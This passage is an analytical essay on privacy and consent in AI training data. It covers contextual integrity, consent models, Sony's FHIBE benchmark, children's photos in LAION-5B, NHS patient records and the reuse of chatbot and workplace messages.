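The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people are not hiding anything. On this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow is appropriate when it fits the legitimate norms of its setting. If a patient tells her doctor about her depression and the doctor tells a specialist, her privacy is intact. If the doctor tells her employer instead, he violates her privacy, although the same number of people know.

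Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information by five features. To judge a new practice, one compares its five features with those of the old practice.

| Feature | A member reads Ruth's post | A curator scrapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Owen (and Ruth) | Owen (and Ruth) |
| Sender | Ruth | The forum's server, or an archive such as Common Crawl |
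| Recipient | Mostly relatives of other drinkers | The curator, then developers and anyone who downloads the dataset |
| Type of information | A relapse in the family | A relapse in the family |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which information passes) | Members confide in one another and can reply; Ruth can delete the post | Nobody tells Ruth; copies remain after she deletes the post |

Three of the five features have changed, even though the post is the same. Nissenbaum similarly notes that people in the street can see the passers-by who see them, whereas a video camera removes this reciprocity. A support forum also depends on reciprocity, since its members share their troubles with one another.

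Ruth's information may cross further boundaries after the curator has finished. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies Nissenbaum's theory to chatbots that remember earlier conversations, describes a case in which a user shares health information to get advice and it then becomes available in a professional setting. The equivalent for Owen would be a model that repeats the story of his relapse to someone checking job applicants.

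In *Large language models and data protection* (2024), the campaign group Privacy International argues that nobody would have expected such training before 2022, so someone who posted in 2016 can hardly have agreed to it. The argument is weaker for posts written today, because many people now know that companies train on the web. But if awareness were enough, a company could make any practice acceptable by doing it openly for long enough. This is why it matters that Nissenbaum's norms have to be legitimate as well as familiar.

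Under the theory, a new flow that breaches the norms may still be justified if it serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the setting itself. Ruth's forum exists to help families cope, and there are plausible arguments on both sides. A developer could say that a chatbot trained on thousands of such posts will give frightened relatives better advice. Ruth could answer that members will stop writing frankly once they expect strangers to copy them, and that the forum will then help nobody.

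Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, thinks this openness would make the theory harmful in court. Companies have better lawyers and appear in case after case, so over time they would persuade honest judges to accept comparisons that favour them. For instance, scholars who use the theory have compared search engines to public libraries. An AI developer would welcome the same comparison, while Ruth would rather compare the developer to a stranger who records a support meeting. Diamantis is predicting how judges would behave without a record of decisions to go on. Still, the worry applies at least as much to curators who assess their own projects, because nobody argues Ruth's side. Contextual integrity is useful for identifying what a curator has to justify, but much less useful for deciding whether the justification succeeds.

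### What the public and AI practitioners think

Norms depend partly on what people accept, so surveys are relevant evidence. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry in 2025. Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train on such material without explicit consent, and 4% were in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour.

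Loakman and Lin discuss these answers as views about copyrighted works and the consent of copyright holders, but their question was broader and vaguer. They asked whether AI companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent", and did not specify whose consent they meant. A respondent may have been thinking of an author who wants to be paid or of someone who doesn't want strangers to see a family picture, so the survey cannot show whether people would want a curator to ask Owen as well as Ruth.

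The survey also used a convenience sample. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a survey site, and most respondents were European. The sample seems to have been unusually pessimistic about AI, since 10% of its public respondents had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, against 17% in a much larger American survey by the Pew Research Center. That could inflate the opposition, but it is unlikely to explain a 90% to 4% majority. A more serious limitation is that the question mentioned no drawbacks. People may answer differently if they learn that a consent rule would make a tool they use worse or more expensive.

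The gap between the two groups matters because practitioners decide what goes into datasets. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners find it burdensome to get permission and may have a conflict of interest, since their careers benefit from faster development, but the study did not test either explanation. Practitioners may also know more about how little any one record contributes to a model. Even so, most of them rejected the view that public data is free to use.

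### The case against requiring consent

None of this proves that curators must ask everyone. A defender of scraping can give up the claim that material may be used simply because it is public, and still have good reasons to oppose a consent rule.

One argument for using public text without asking is that a single record contributes very little. Dolma, an open training set, contains three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If Ruth wrote a 200-word post, it would make up about one ten-billionth of the set. Nobody could tell a model trained with her post from one trained without it, so it seems odd to say that the developer has taken something important from her.

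This is a strong argument against owing Ruth a large payment, but a weaker one against respecting her wishes, because if the model works just as well without her post, the curator loses nothing by leaving it out. The same reasoning applies to every other post in the set, yet the model depends on all of them together. Owen's risk also doesn't shrink in proportion as the set grows, because a searchable file reveals his relapse just as clearly if it contains ten billion other posts.

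Defenders can also argue that scraping benefits many people. Search engines depend on it, and Ruth may well have found the forum through one. Journalists and researchers scrape to find out what companies and governments are doing. If the data included only people who said yes, models might learn little about those most reluctant to be recorded, and so serve them badly. Solove and Hartzog similarly argue that if scraping were legal in the United States and illegal in Europe, models would reflect American life more than European life. These benefits are real but unevenly shared. Owen bears a risk that most users of the model do not, and he may never use it.

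Asking everyone is also impossible in practice, because forum members use nicknames, abandon their email addresses and die. Asking Owen would invade the privacy that asking is meant to protect. A curator would first have to work out who he is and then write to him about his addiction, which would end the obscurity that has protected him so far.

This seems to me the best argument against a universal duty to ask, but it does not follow that a curator may go ahead. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with old patient records. Under American rules, they cannot waive consent on their own. A review board can, but only if asking is impracticable, the risk is minimal, and the waiver will not harm the patients' rights and welfare. A curator who can neither ask people nor show that the risk to them is low can still leave the records out.

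Finally, a strict consent rule might favour the largest companies, much as Solove and Hartzog warn that a ban on scraping would favour platforms that already hold huge amounts of user data. Google and X have both changed their privacy policies to cover AI training, and Reddit began charging for bulk access to its posts in 2023. The owner of Ruth's forum could add a sentence to its terms, treat every member who stays as having agreed, and sell the archive at a price that a rich company could pay but a university laboratory probably could not. Ruth would be no better informed than before, and nobody would have asked Owen. A strict rule would even have stopped Hong and colleagues' audit of CommonPool, because they did not ask the people in its images for consent.

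### Solove's case for limiting use instead

Solove (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, objects to consent for nearly the opposite reason: he thinks it demands too little of companies. He calls the model of individual control over data "doomed" because it gives people a job they cannot do. He cites an estimate that reading every privacy notice one encounters would take more than 200 hours a year. Even someone who read them all could not judge the risk of having their data in a training set, because that risk depends on the other records in the set and on what a model can infer from the combination.

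Refusing would not fully protect Ruth's family either. A model can learn from other people's posts how relapses usually unfold, and a company could use that model to make guesses about Owen. These guesses draw on many people's data, so one person's refusal barely affects them. Solove concludes that the law should control how organisations collect and use data, and rely less on individuals to defend themselves.

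He and Hartzog propose that an organisation be allowed to scrape personal data in bulk only if this serves the public, the risk of harm is reasonable and the benefits are in proportion. The organisation could make a profit, but profit alone would not justify the scraping. Lawmakers might also forbid some purposes outright, such as collecting biometric data, and give academics and journalists explicit protection. Such a rule fits the risks much better than one based on consent. Ruth's forum could be off limits even if every member had clicked "accept", and an archive of bicycle repair tips could be open without anyone's consent.

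Under this test, someone has to decide what the public interest is. Solove and Hartzog admit that this will be contested, and companies would surely argue that almost any useful model qualifies. Ruth and Owen also have no say. A regulator might approve a use that Owen finds repugnant, such as a tool that helps employers spot applicants with a drinking problem.

The disagreement is about what consent is for. If its purpose is to protect people from harm, Solove has shown that it does this badly when millions of people deal with thousands of companies. But consent also matters because some decisions about a person's life belong to that person, who may refuse even a harmless use. Limits on use cannot replace this right to refuse, but the two can be combined by forbidding some uses regardless of consent and letting people refuse the rest. Solove leaves room for this by accepting that individual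 rights sometimes help. His criticism is also strongest against the box that a website asks its users to tick, and much weaker against a curator who recruits a few thousand people, explains the project to each of them and accepts refusals.

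## What does valid consent to being in a dataset require?

Andrews and colleagues apply informed consent, the standard used in medical research, to datasets. People must have enough information to decide, understand that information, and be free from coercion and undue influence. These requirements suit a drug trial, which has a plan and an end date, but a published dataset may have neither because other people can keep finding new uses for it.

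Suppose a university laboratory wants to make speech recognition work better for people who stammer. Samir, who stammers, is willing to record some sentences, and the laboratory plans to publish all the recordings. Five years later, one company might use them to improve a dictation app. Another might clone Samir's voice, or train a program that screens out job applicants who stammer.

### Consent when nobody knows the later uses

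The laboratory can tell Samir who will be able to download the recordings, whether companies may use them, which uses the licence forbids, and that it cannot recall copies. A form stating only that his voice will "support research" leaves all this out. Because nobody can foresee every use, Samir cannot weigh each one, so the most important thing to tell him is how little control anyone will have over the recordings.

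Samir also has to understand what he is agreeing to, which a signature does not show. A better check would be to ask him what would happen if he changed his mind after a company had downloaded his recording. Andrews and colleagues recommend plain-language forms because the public knows little about AI. A bad translation can even breach the terms on which people gave consent, according to Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 30 curators for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*. One interviewee had left decisions about the Spanish wording to the translators.

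Samir must also be free to refuse. If his speech therapist recruits him, he may worry that saying no will affect his treatment, even if the therapist would never hold it against him. Andrews and colleagues count the right to withdraw at any time as part of voluntariness. That right matters more when later uses are unknown, because Samir may first hear of a use he objects to years after he signed.

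### Broad consent, consent to a stated purpose, and dynamic consent

Curators can ask for consent in three main ways, which differ in who decides about a new use.

| Form of consent | What Samir agrees to | What happens if a company wants to clone voices |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Any future research or development | The laboratory decides without him |
| Stated purpose | Better speech recognition for people who stammer | The laboratory must refuse or ask him again |
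| Dynamic | Whatever he selects in an online interface, which can show him each new proposal | He sees the request and can say no |

Broad consent is easy to administer and leaves room for unplanned discoveries, but it requires Samir to accept risks that nobody has described to him. It also fits poorly with the GDPR, which requires consent to be "specific". Consent for a stated purpose gives him something definite to judge, but it can block uses he would welcome, such as research into his mother's speech disorder, if the laboratory has lost touch with him.

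Dynamic consent, which some medical studies already use, seems to solve both problems, but only if people read the requests and the laboratory controls access. If Samir gets a request every week, he will probably start approving them unread, and Solove's objection to privacy notices applies again. Once the recordings are on the open web, the voice-cloning company can get them without sending him a request. Dynamic consent therefore suits data that stay on the curator's own servers, while a published dataset has to rely on a stated purpose and a licence that enforces it.

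Andrews and colleagues suggest another option, a steering board or charitable trust on which representative participants decide how others may use the data. Samir would lose his personal veto, but people who share his stake would read each proposal properly. For a dataset of a few thousand people, that may protect him better than a stream of messages.

### Purpose statements and purpose creep

The quality of consent to a stated purpose depends on how well that purpose is stated. Andrews and colleagues want curators to write a purpose statement before they collect any data, explaining why they want the data, what it should contain, who will use it and which uses they will allow. Datasheets contain similar information, but curators usually write them after collection, when they can adjust their account to fit the data they have.

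A written statement of purpose, made before data collection, guards against purpose creep, the gradual spread of data into uses that people never agreed to. If a laboratory has written that nobody may use its recordings to judge job applicants, a colleague who later proposes a hiring tool has to argue against that dated statement. Andrews and colleagues also suggest that reviewers examine the statement before collection starts. Some journals already accept studies based on their plans, and a similar promise to publish would make it less risky for a team to spend money on consent.

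A vague statement of purpose, such as "to advance AI research", gives little protection because it rules out almost nothing. A precise statement can also fail if the licence does not repeat it, as happened with the CommonPool curators' warning about deployed software.

Even a well-meant new use can exceed what people agreed to. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) criticises the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford for exhibiting faces from three research datasets. Ethics committees had overseen all three, and the people in them had consented to research, but nobody had asked them about an art exhibition. A face from one of the datasets, JAFFE, also became the icon of the pair's web page and appeared whenever someone shared the page on social media. Paglen and Crawford were criticising how AI researchers use people's pictures, but they still needed consent. Asking afterwards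 would not have been enough, because by then the people pictured could no longer prevent the use.

### What Andrews and colleagues recommend

The recommendations of Andrews and colleagues, who all worked at Sony AI, concern pictures of people for testing models. They did not design them for the enormous sets used in training. Their starting point is that curators should get explicit consent from everyone a picture shows or otherwise identifies. They treat vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on circumstances as well as age or illness, so a healthy adult may need protection if an employer or university is doing the asking. (For children, they want a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement.)

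People should be able to withdraw from a dataset easily and without needing the internet, because some will notice a privacy risk only after they have signed. Andrews and colleagues contrast this with FFHQ, a dataset of scraped faces whose curators remove people on request, and call that option hollow because people who never agreed to be in a dataset may not know they are in it.

The recommendation is to remove bystanders from images entirely, including their clothes and accessories, along with any private text in the scene. Blurring their faces is not enough, because software can re-identify people from their bodies at rates better than chance. Human reviewers should check the edited images, partly because software that detects pedestrians works less well on people with darker skin.

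Andrews and colleagues are more selective about metadata. They would replace exact coordinates with a city and country and delete private details users have added, but keep camera settings, which help show whether a model fails on pictures from certain cameras. They would also record where each person lives, because that determines their privacy rights. People should describe their own age, pronouns and ancestry, since a stranger who guesses from a picture may be wrong and cause distress.

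They recommend paying people more than their country's minimum wage, with higher rates for harder tasks. Paying too little exploits people, and paying too much may lead them to accept a risk against their better judgement. They concede that all this is expensive and may overwhelm small laboratories, which they suggest could pool their resources.

### How Sony AI recruited and informed people

In November 2025, a Sony AI team that included Andrews published a dataset built on these recommendations, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers can use it to check whether a model that detects faces or recognises poses works equally well for everyone. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that developers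 who wanted to check for bias previously had to rely on pictures collected without proper consent.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail. Sony considered ten data vendors, companies that recruit people and collect their pictures, and chose four. The vendors accepted only adults. Xiang told AIhub that including children would have made the dataset more useful but raised complicated questions about privacy and rights. The vendors also excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under American sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Washington and Texas. Hutiri and Hoag do not explain the choice of states, but Andrews and colleagues had named the same four as places where automated processing of biometric data needs special care. If that was the reason, some of the Americans with the strongest legal protection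 could not take part.

Participants learned far more than most people do before their picture enters a dataset. The invitation gave the pay range and said that their pictures and demographic details would become public, and that strangers might misuse them for deepfakes, catfishing (posing as someone else online) or political purposes. Everyone in the final pictures, including any second person, had to sign a consent form covering the release of their face, body and biometric information.

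There is less evidence that participants understood what they were agreeing to. All the materials were in English, so each participant had to answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly, with a second attempt if they failed. If each question had four options, someone guessing at random would have had about a 29% chance of passing within two attempts. The test also measured English, and a fluent speaker can still misunderstand what it means to make images of their face public. A policy specialist on the project recalls in Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) that participants read the risks and asked questions. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the team that ran the project.

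An outside review board approved the collection as posing no more than minimal risk because, according to the datasheet, taking a photograph is unlikely to cause physical or financial harm. That is true, but the main risk comes from releasing the photograph. Hutiri and Hoag compare that risk to the risk of posting pictures on social media. The comparison understates the risk, because a picture on social media rarely comes with a file listing the person's age, ancestry, nationality and skin tone.

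### Labels, bystanders and permitted uses

Participants described themselves and could decline to answer some sensitive questions. Sony publishes disability, pregnancy, height and weight only as totals for the whole group. Xiang told AIhub that the team asked for pronouns and left out sex and gender identity, which it considered more sensitive. One passage in the datasheet lists sex and gender identity among the details people reported, but its fuller list of labels includes pronouns and neither of those.

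Sony removed bystanders by "inpainting", in which software replaces a person with plausible background. Xiang says in Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) that the team considered blurring but found that inpainting protected privacy better and preserved the scene. Reviewers checked the results. The team also removed number plates, letters, lit screens and other identifying details, and replaced exact coordinates with a city and country.

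A participant can fake consent by submitting a stranger's picture. Sony searched the web for matching images, a check that Hutiri and Hoag admit is imperfect. Asking for a driving licence would have caught more impostors, but the team decided this would be too intrusive.

Users may test models with FHIBE but may not train on it, except to build tools that detect or reduce bias. They may not try to identify participants, infer their ethnicity or religion, or test systems for law enforcement or emotion recognition. These limits make the consent much more specific than consent to "AI research". But a company could still use FHIBE to find and fix weaknesses in a general face-matching product, which a customer could later use for surveillance.

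A participant who withdraws from FHIBE keeps the payment. Sony promises to act within 30 days, release a new version without the person's pictures, and email every registered user to ask them to delete the old one. Several curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed could not send such an email, because they had no way of knowing who used their data. Sony keeps a list of everyone who downloads the dataset but does not monitor how they use it, so deletion depends on their cooperation. Participants also had to accept that withdrawal would not undo software or publications that others had already derived from their pictures.

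### What it cost, and who judged the result

Sony spent about $308,500 collecting the images and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That is roughly $74 per published image, not counting the work of 25 staff. GeoDE, a set of about 62,000 pictures of objects without identifiable people, cost $1.08 per image. These costs are not directly comparable, because Sony also paid for detailed labels and discarded many pictures, but they give some idea of how much more it costs to include people properly.

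The project took more than three years. Xiang had expected that following ethicists' recommendations, including the team's own, would be fairly straightforward, but Sony had to build its own checking software and hire specialists to inspect every batch after the vendors had checked it. Some vendors met their diversity targets with stereotyped pictures in which only white people were swimming or doing yoga, while others stood in front of plain backdrops. The published set has too few older people and too many people of African and Asian ancestry to match the planned balance. According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025), Sony also required vendors to make only a "best effort" to find diverse annotators.

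The team compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets and concluded that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. That is probably right, because the earlier standard was low. In a 2020 survey by *Nature*, only 40% of facial recognition researchers thought they needed informed consent from people in a face database, according to ID Tech Wire's *Academic Community Split Over Ethics of Biometric Facial Recognition Research*. Still, the same group helped to write the recommendations, built and documented the dataset, and compared it with the others. Peer review at *Nature* and the outside ethics board provide some check, but neither replaces independent interviews with participants about what they thought they had agreed to.

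*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes FACES, an earlier psychology dataset of facial expressions, whose makers got consent from every participant because there were few of them. Sony's achievement was to get everyone's consent across 81 countries and publish enough detail for others to find problems with its process.

### Payment and undue inducement

Sony required vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage, a slightly lower floor than Andrews and colleagues had recommended. It also required them to report their hourly rates for each country and explain how they had set them. This improved on common practice. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that pay on a project had seemed fair but the exact figures were confidential.

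Hutiri and Hoag do not disclose in the datasheet what participants received. If the whole $308,500 had gone to the 1,981 people in the published images, each would have received about $156, but the vendors presumably kept part of it. That seems too little to overwhelm most people's judgement, though it might where $156 is several weeks' wages. Because local minimum wages differ, two people who face the same risk of a deepfake may also receive very different sums. An hourly wage pays for time spent taking pictures, but the exposure can last up to 20 years, the longest Sony says it will keep anyone's data.

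Higher pay would be fairer, but it could also be more coercive. Andrews and colleagues mention an effort to reduce racial bias in which recruiters approached homeless people of colour, and they warn that money can become an inducement when someone takes part out of need. Yet cutting the pay or turning poor people away could leave them worse off and make the dataset less representative. That is a persuasive objection to doing either when the risk to participants is small. When the risk is large, it is better to reduce it, for example by keeping the pictures on a controlled server, so that people who need the money don't have to accept a dangerous arrangement to get it. Paying people even if they later withdraw, as Sony does, also helps, because nobody has to stay in the dataset to keep the money.

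### Uyghur faces and harm to a group

A person can also consent to research that others then use against that person's group. Andrews and colleagues give the example of software that distinguishes Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces, and write that the researchers had obtained informed consent. *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of this kind, but the evidence that its subjects consented is very weak.

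The researchers photographed 300 students aged 18 to 22, 100 from each group, at Dalian Minzu University in China. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that their best method identified ethnicity with 78% accuracy. IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, obtained the consent form. It was undated and unsigned, described the research only as "non-commercial", and did not mention recognising ethnicity. The university's approval letter was dated two months after the researchers submitted their paper.

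Curtin University in Australia, where one of the authors worked, investigated and asked the publisher, Wiley, to retract the paper in 2021. According to Times Higher Education's *Chinese facial recognition scholar ignored questions, went home*, the author had failed to provide evidence of ethical approval or of the students' consent. That does not prove that no student agreed. A publisher's note, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), states that the Chinese university had approved the ethics and consent arrangements. But the journal's *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) raised doubts about when the researchers had taken the pictures. The authors gave the year as 2014, but pictures from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper.

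Even a signed form might not have established valid consent. The Petrie-Flom Center's *DNA Phenotyping Experiment on Uighurs Raises Ethical Questions About Informed Consent* (2019) questions whether scientists could have obtained it for Uyghur DNA samples, given the political climate in China. The students were not in Xinjiang, where repression of Uyghurs is most severe, but a young Uyghur at a Chinese university may still have found it hard to refuse a government-funded project. Andrews and colleagues want curators to shield people from this sort of pressure.

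Wiley at first defended the paper by arguing that face recognition improves when researchers include people who are not white. That is a good argument for FHIBE, which was built to find out which people models serve badly. It does not fit a study whose authors found that the facial regions they used to recognise ethnicity were unsuitable for general face recognition. According to Kirsty Needham of Reuters, they also wrote that face recognition had great potential in "border control, customs check, and public security". Chinese police already use software that alerts them when a camera films someone who looks Uyghur, but IPVM does not show that this study contributed to it.

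Even if all hundred Uyghur students had read a complete form, understood it and agreed without pressure, they could have consented only to the use of their own faces, and not on behalf of the millions of other Uyghurs whom such software would also recognise. A student who later withdrew would gain little, since software trained on the other 99 could still pick him out in a crowd. Asking the whole group doesn't solve the problem when it has no representatives who can safely refuse. For uses like this, banning the purpose protects people better than any consent form, and the ban has to apply to the developers and police who use the software as well as the curator who collects the faces.

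## What more is owed for children's images, health records and private messages?

Samir, the volunteer with a stammer, is an adult who can read a form and turn the laboratory down. Many people whose data is used for training are not in that position. Some are too young to judge a risk, some depend on whoever holds their data, and some told a doctor or a colleague something in confidence. The harm can also be more serious than usual, because nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis or a sexualised picture of a child.

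European law gives some kinds of data extra protection because of their subject matter. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping restate that companies may not process "special categories" of data, which include health data, without a specific exemption. The draft allows some leeway when a company scrapes such data incidentally, provided it has taken steps to keep the data out and stop it spreading. But photographs and messages do not fall into a special category merely because they show a child or were written in confidence. The draft also covers only data scraped from elsewhere, so it offers no guidance to a hospital, chatbot company or employer that reuses its own records, although the GDPR still applies.

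### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, which had gone offline six months earlier because of the abuse images in it. One shows a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the data embedded in the file give both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported finding 190 more photographs, these of Australian children. One shows two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gives their full names, ages and preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could not find this information elsewhere on the internet.

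By September, the count had reached 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). The researchers had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. At least one entry in eight would have shown a child from one of these two countries. That share is far too high for a random sample, so the researchers presumably searched for children, and the figures can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. Such pictures were evidently easy to find, though. LAION-5B was not unusual in this, since the 2025 audit of CommonPool also found young children with unblurred faces.

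Some of the families had been careful. One picture came from a YouTube video whose maker had set it to "unlisted", which kept it out of YouTube's search results. Schools and hired photographers had uploaded others to pages the parents may not have controlled. Australia's First Nations face a further problem, because many of these peoples restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning. A family can take down its own copy of a photograph, but it cannot stop a model from reproducing the image.

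LAION confirmed the findings and removed the pictures from its next release. It also told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, and that this was the most effective protection. Taking a picture down does prevent anyone from making new copies through its link. But LAION's position gives this job to families who did not know about the dataset, and some of the children were two years old.

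Human Rights Watch also argues that the children's pictures helped models produce sexual deepfakes of other children. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. The deepfakes it describes, of at least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne, started from pictures on the girls' own social media profiles. The complaint that the dataset exposed children without their consent is better supported.

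The risk from a school photograph has grown since many schools decided to publish theirs. Between January and March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, received more than 100 reports of anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff with images from official school pages, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). These reports concern the misuse of images and are not evidence about any training set, but a scraper can reach the same pages. eSafety now advises schools to consider a picture's purpose, consent, audience and identifying details before publishing it, and a curator should consider much the same things before copying one.

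### Why a child's refusal should prevail

Suppose Samir's laboratory also wants recordings of children and approaches the parents of Ella, a nine-year-old who stammers. Andrews and colleagues would require her parents' consent first. The laboratory would then explain the project to Ella in words she understands, perhaps by playing her another child's recording and telling her that strangers can hear it too. If she agrees, she has given assent, the agreement of someone who cannot legally consent. If she says no, the laboratory should not record her, even if her parents have consented.

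Parents can normally overrule a nine-year-old, and they are right to do so when she refuses a vaccine, because she would be worse off without it. But Ella loses nothing if the laboratory records someone else. Most of the benefit goes to developers and future users, while she may have to live with a public recording of her stammer for seventy years. The rule has good reason to treat her yes differently from her no, since agreeing could expose her to voice cloning, which she cannot be expected to foresee, and she would lose very little by refusing, even if that were a mistake.

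If enough children refuse, speech recognition could go on failing children who stammer, like Ella, and that would be a real loss. The laboratory can recruit more widely or keep the recordings on its own server, which may well persuade some of those who refused. Babies are a harder case because they can neither assent nor refuse. A guardian has to decide alone, so the curator should at least let the child withdraw later. That promise is difficult to keep if anyone can download the dataset.

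Adults can also find it hard to refuse, so Andrews and colleagues follow the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission in taking a "contextual" approach, which judges vulnerability by a person's circumstances. They suggest remedies such as extra explanation, assurances about payment, involving participants in the project's design, and protecting them from anyone with authority over them. These remedies all assume that someone asks for consent, and the holders of medical records often do not ask.

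### Foresight and the records of 57 million patients

Foresight is a model that predicts a patient's next medical event, such as a heart attack or a new diagnosis. Researchers at two London universities trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre linked to the project, argued that early predictions could let doctors prevent illness instead of treating it.

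Within weeks, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had said that nobody had told it the training data included family doctors' records collected for Covid-19 research, and had asked NHS England to report itself to the privacy regulator. The College's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in a statement from the RCGP (2025) that doctors wanted to be sure "data isn't being used beyond its scope". In July 2026, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused.

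The safeguards were much better than those of any scraped dataset. The researchers had built on Meta's Llama 2, but the records and their model stayed in a secure NHS system, and Meta received no patient data. NHS England could also say the project fell within the original purpose, because it describes the project's aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. But predicting heart attacks across a whole population goes well beyond what most patients would have understood by Covid research.

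Confidentiality limits what the people who hold a health record may do with it, even if nobody outside the NHS sees it. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee family doctor, explains that each family practice in England is legally responsible for its patients' records and decides how to share them. She writes that patients "trust us with their most intimate stories". If patients come to expect undisclosed reuse, some may tell their doctors less, and their own treatment would suffer. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential says that researchers are working around patients' choices instead of honouring them.

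NHS England could not have asked 57 million people individually, but it could have told the doctors' committee before training began and published the new purpose. Doing both would have taken little effort and might have saved the project more than a year.

### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification usually means deleting names, addresses and similar details. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports experts' warnings that what remains may still identify someone. For example, a record might show that a woman born in 1958 had twins at 41, broke her wrist in 2009 and began treatment for depression in 2016. A neighbour who knows about the twins and the wrist could probably pick out her record and learn about the depression.

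A curator can make this harder by blurring dates or deleting rare events. But Foresight learns from the order of events in each patient's history, so every deletion removes information the model needs. For records like these, restricting who can access the data protects patients better than removing names.

Control can fail too. In November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York said that patient information had been improperly used in radiology AI research, which it had discovered on 6 September (Stempniak, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The same month, a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio was reported (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital uses an app from the company Abridge to record and transcribe consultations. The plaintiffs allege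 that it let Abridge take recordings made for note-taking and use them to improve its products. No court has tested the claim.

### Chatbot conversations and the default setting

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and the companies that run them already hold these conversations, so they don't need to scrape them. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats from personal accounts unless users declined, which it had not done by default before. Existing users saw a window with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch already set to allow training. Anyone who left the switch on also let the company keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

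The change brought Anthropic into line with its competitors. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default and that four appeared to include children's chats. The study examined the companies' policies, which may permit more than the companies do.

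The policies differed more in what users lost by refusing. In late 2025, people could turn off training in ChatGPT or Claude and keep their chat history. In Google's Gemini, the equivalent setting also stopped the app from saving chats to the user's history. Once human reviewers had read a conversation, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. All three companies promised not to train on business customers' data by default, but people using personal accounts had to turn training off themselves.

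Companies have a fair reason to want these conversations, because they can use them to find where a model misunderstands people or gives poor advice. But the same switch covers spreadsheet questions and conversations about self-harm, and a default that is tolerable for spreadsheet questions is much harder to defend for conversations about self-harm. The switch also doesn't protect other people whom users mention. A user who asks how to help a suicidal friend reveals the friend's condition, and the friend can't use the switch to object.

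### The market in work emails

When the American budget airline Spirit shut down in May 2026, it left behind about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages from Microsoft Teams. Google won them at a bankruptcy auction for $10 million, less than two cents each, and intends to train AI models on them. The flight attendants' union found the plan in a bankruptcy filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*.

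The union objected in court that the deal protected consumers rather than employees. The journalist Joshua Hong reported in *‘Adding insult to injury’* (2026) that the terms excluded information about "a consumer" and anything that privacy law counts as personal data, but did not mention employees. Many American state privacy acts do not cover people as employees, so that wording could leave the staff unprotected. Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because another company would de-identify everything first.

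The union also worried that de-identification would preserve "referential integrity", meaning that the same person gets the same substitute everywhere. If software replaces a flight attendant's name with "Person 4817" in every message, a reader can still follow Person 4817 through years of correspondence, and a single mention of her wedding date may identify her. Yet a developer has good reason to want this consistency, since an email thread makes little sense if the participants' names keep changing. Google's problem resembles Foresight's, because the links between records make the data useful but can also reveal who people are.

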